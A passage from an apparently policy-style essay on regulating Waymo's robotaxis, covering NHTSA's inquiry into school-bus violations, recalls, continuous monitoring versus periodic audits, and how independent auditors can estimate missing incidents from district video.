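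Both sides need to know how many stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, asked for this number for every car. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident and what its remote assistants did, and requested video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it. For each incident, Waymo had to explain the system's decision and show the paths it had planned and predicted. Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to answer.

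### Continuous data and outside auditors

The school-bus case is a good reason to prefer continuous data to periodic visits. An auditor who inspected Waymo in July 2025 would have found nothing wrong with its behaviour around school buses, because the fault appeared only with the August release. The next annual visit, in July 2026, would have come months after the fix. Monitoring recorded an event within about a week of the software reaching most of the fleet.

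Continuous data also lets a company restrict its cars before it has a repair, and sooner than any audit schedule would allow. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. The company tightened its weather restrictions the same day and began a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). NHTSA (2026) confirms that the permanent remedy was still under development at the time of its notice. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving in another recall because its cars might enter closed construction zones.

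But the same data stream leaves many decisions to the operator. Waymo chose to limit its driving on flooded roads and freeways, but not around Austin's schools. It also decided which events belonged to the fault it was recalling, and its Safety Board chose human drivers as a comparison. These decisions may all be defensible, but an outsider who receives only the resulting figures can't tell whether they are.

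Operators can report incidents promptly when their reporting duties are clear. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The school-bus violations involved no collisions, so nobody had defined in advance which of them Waymo had to report or how quickly.

An auditor with independent records can test whether the operator's data is complete. Suppose the operator's log for a city contains 40 illegal passes of school buses and the school district has video of 19. If 15 of those 19 are also in the log, the log seems to capture about 79% of violations, and the true total is probably about 51 (40 × 19/15). This assumes that the log and the cameras miss events independently. If both tend to miss the same events, for example on routes where few buses have cameras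 and the cars' perception is poor, the true total is higher than this estimate. The calculation is simple, but someone outside the company has to obtain the videos, match them to the log and ask why four are missing.
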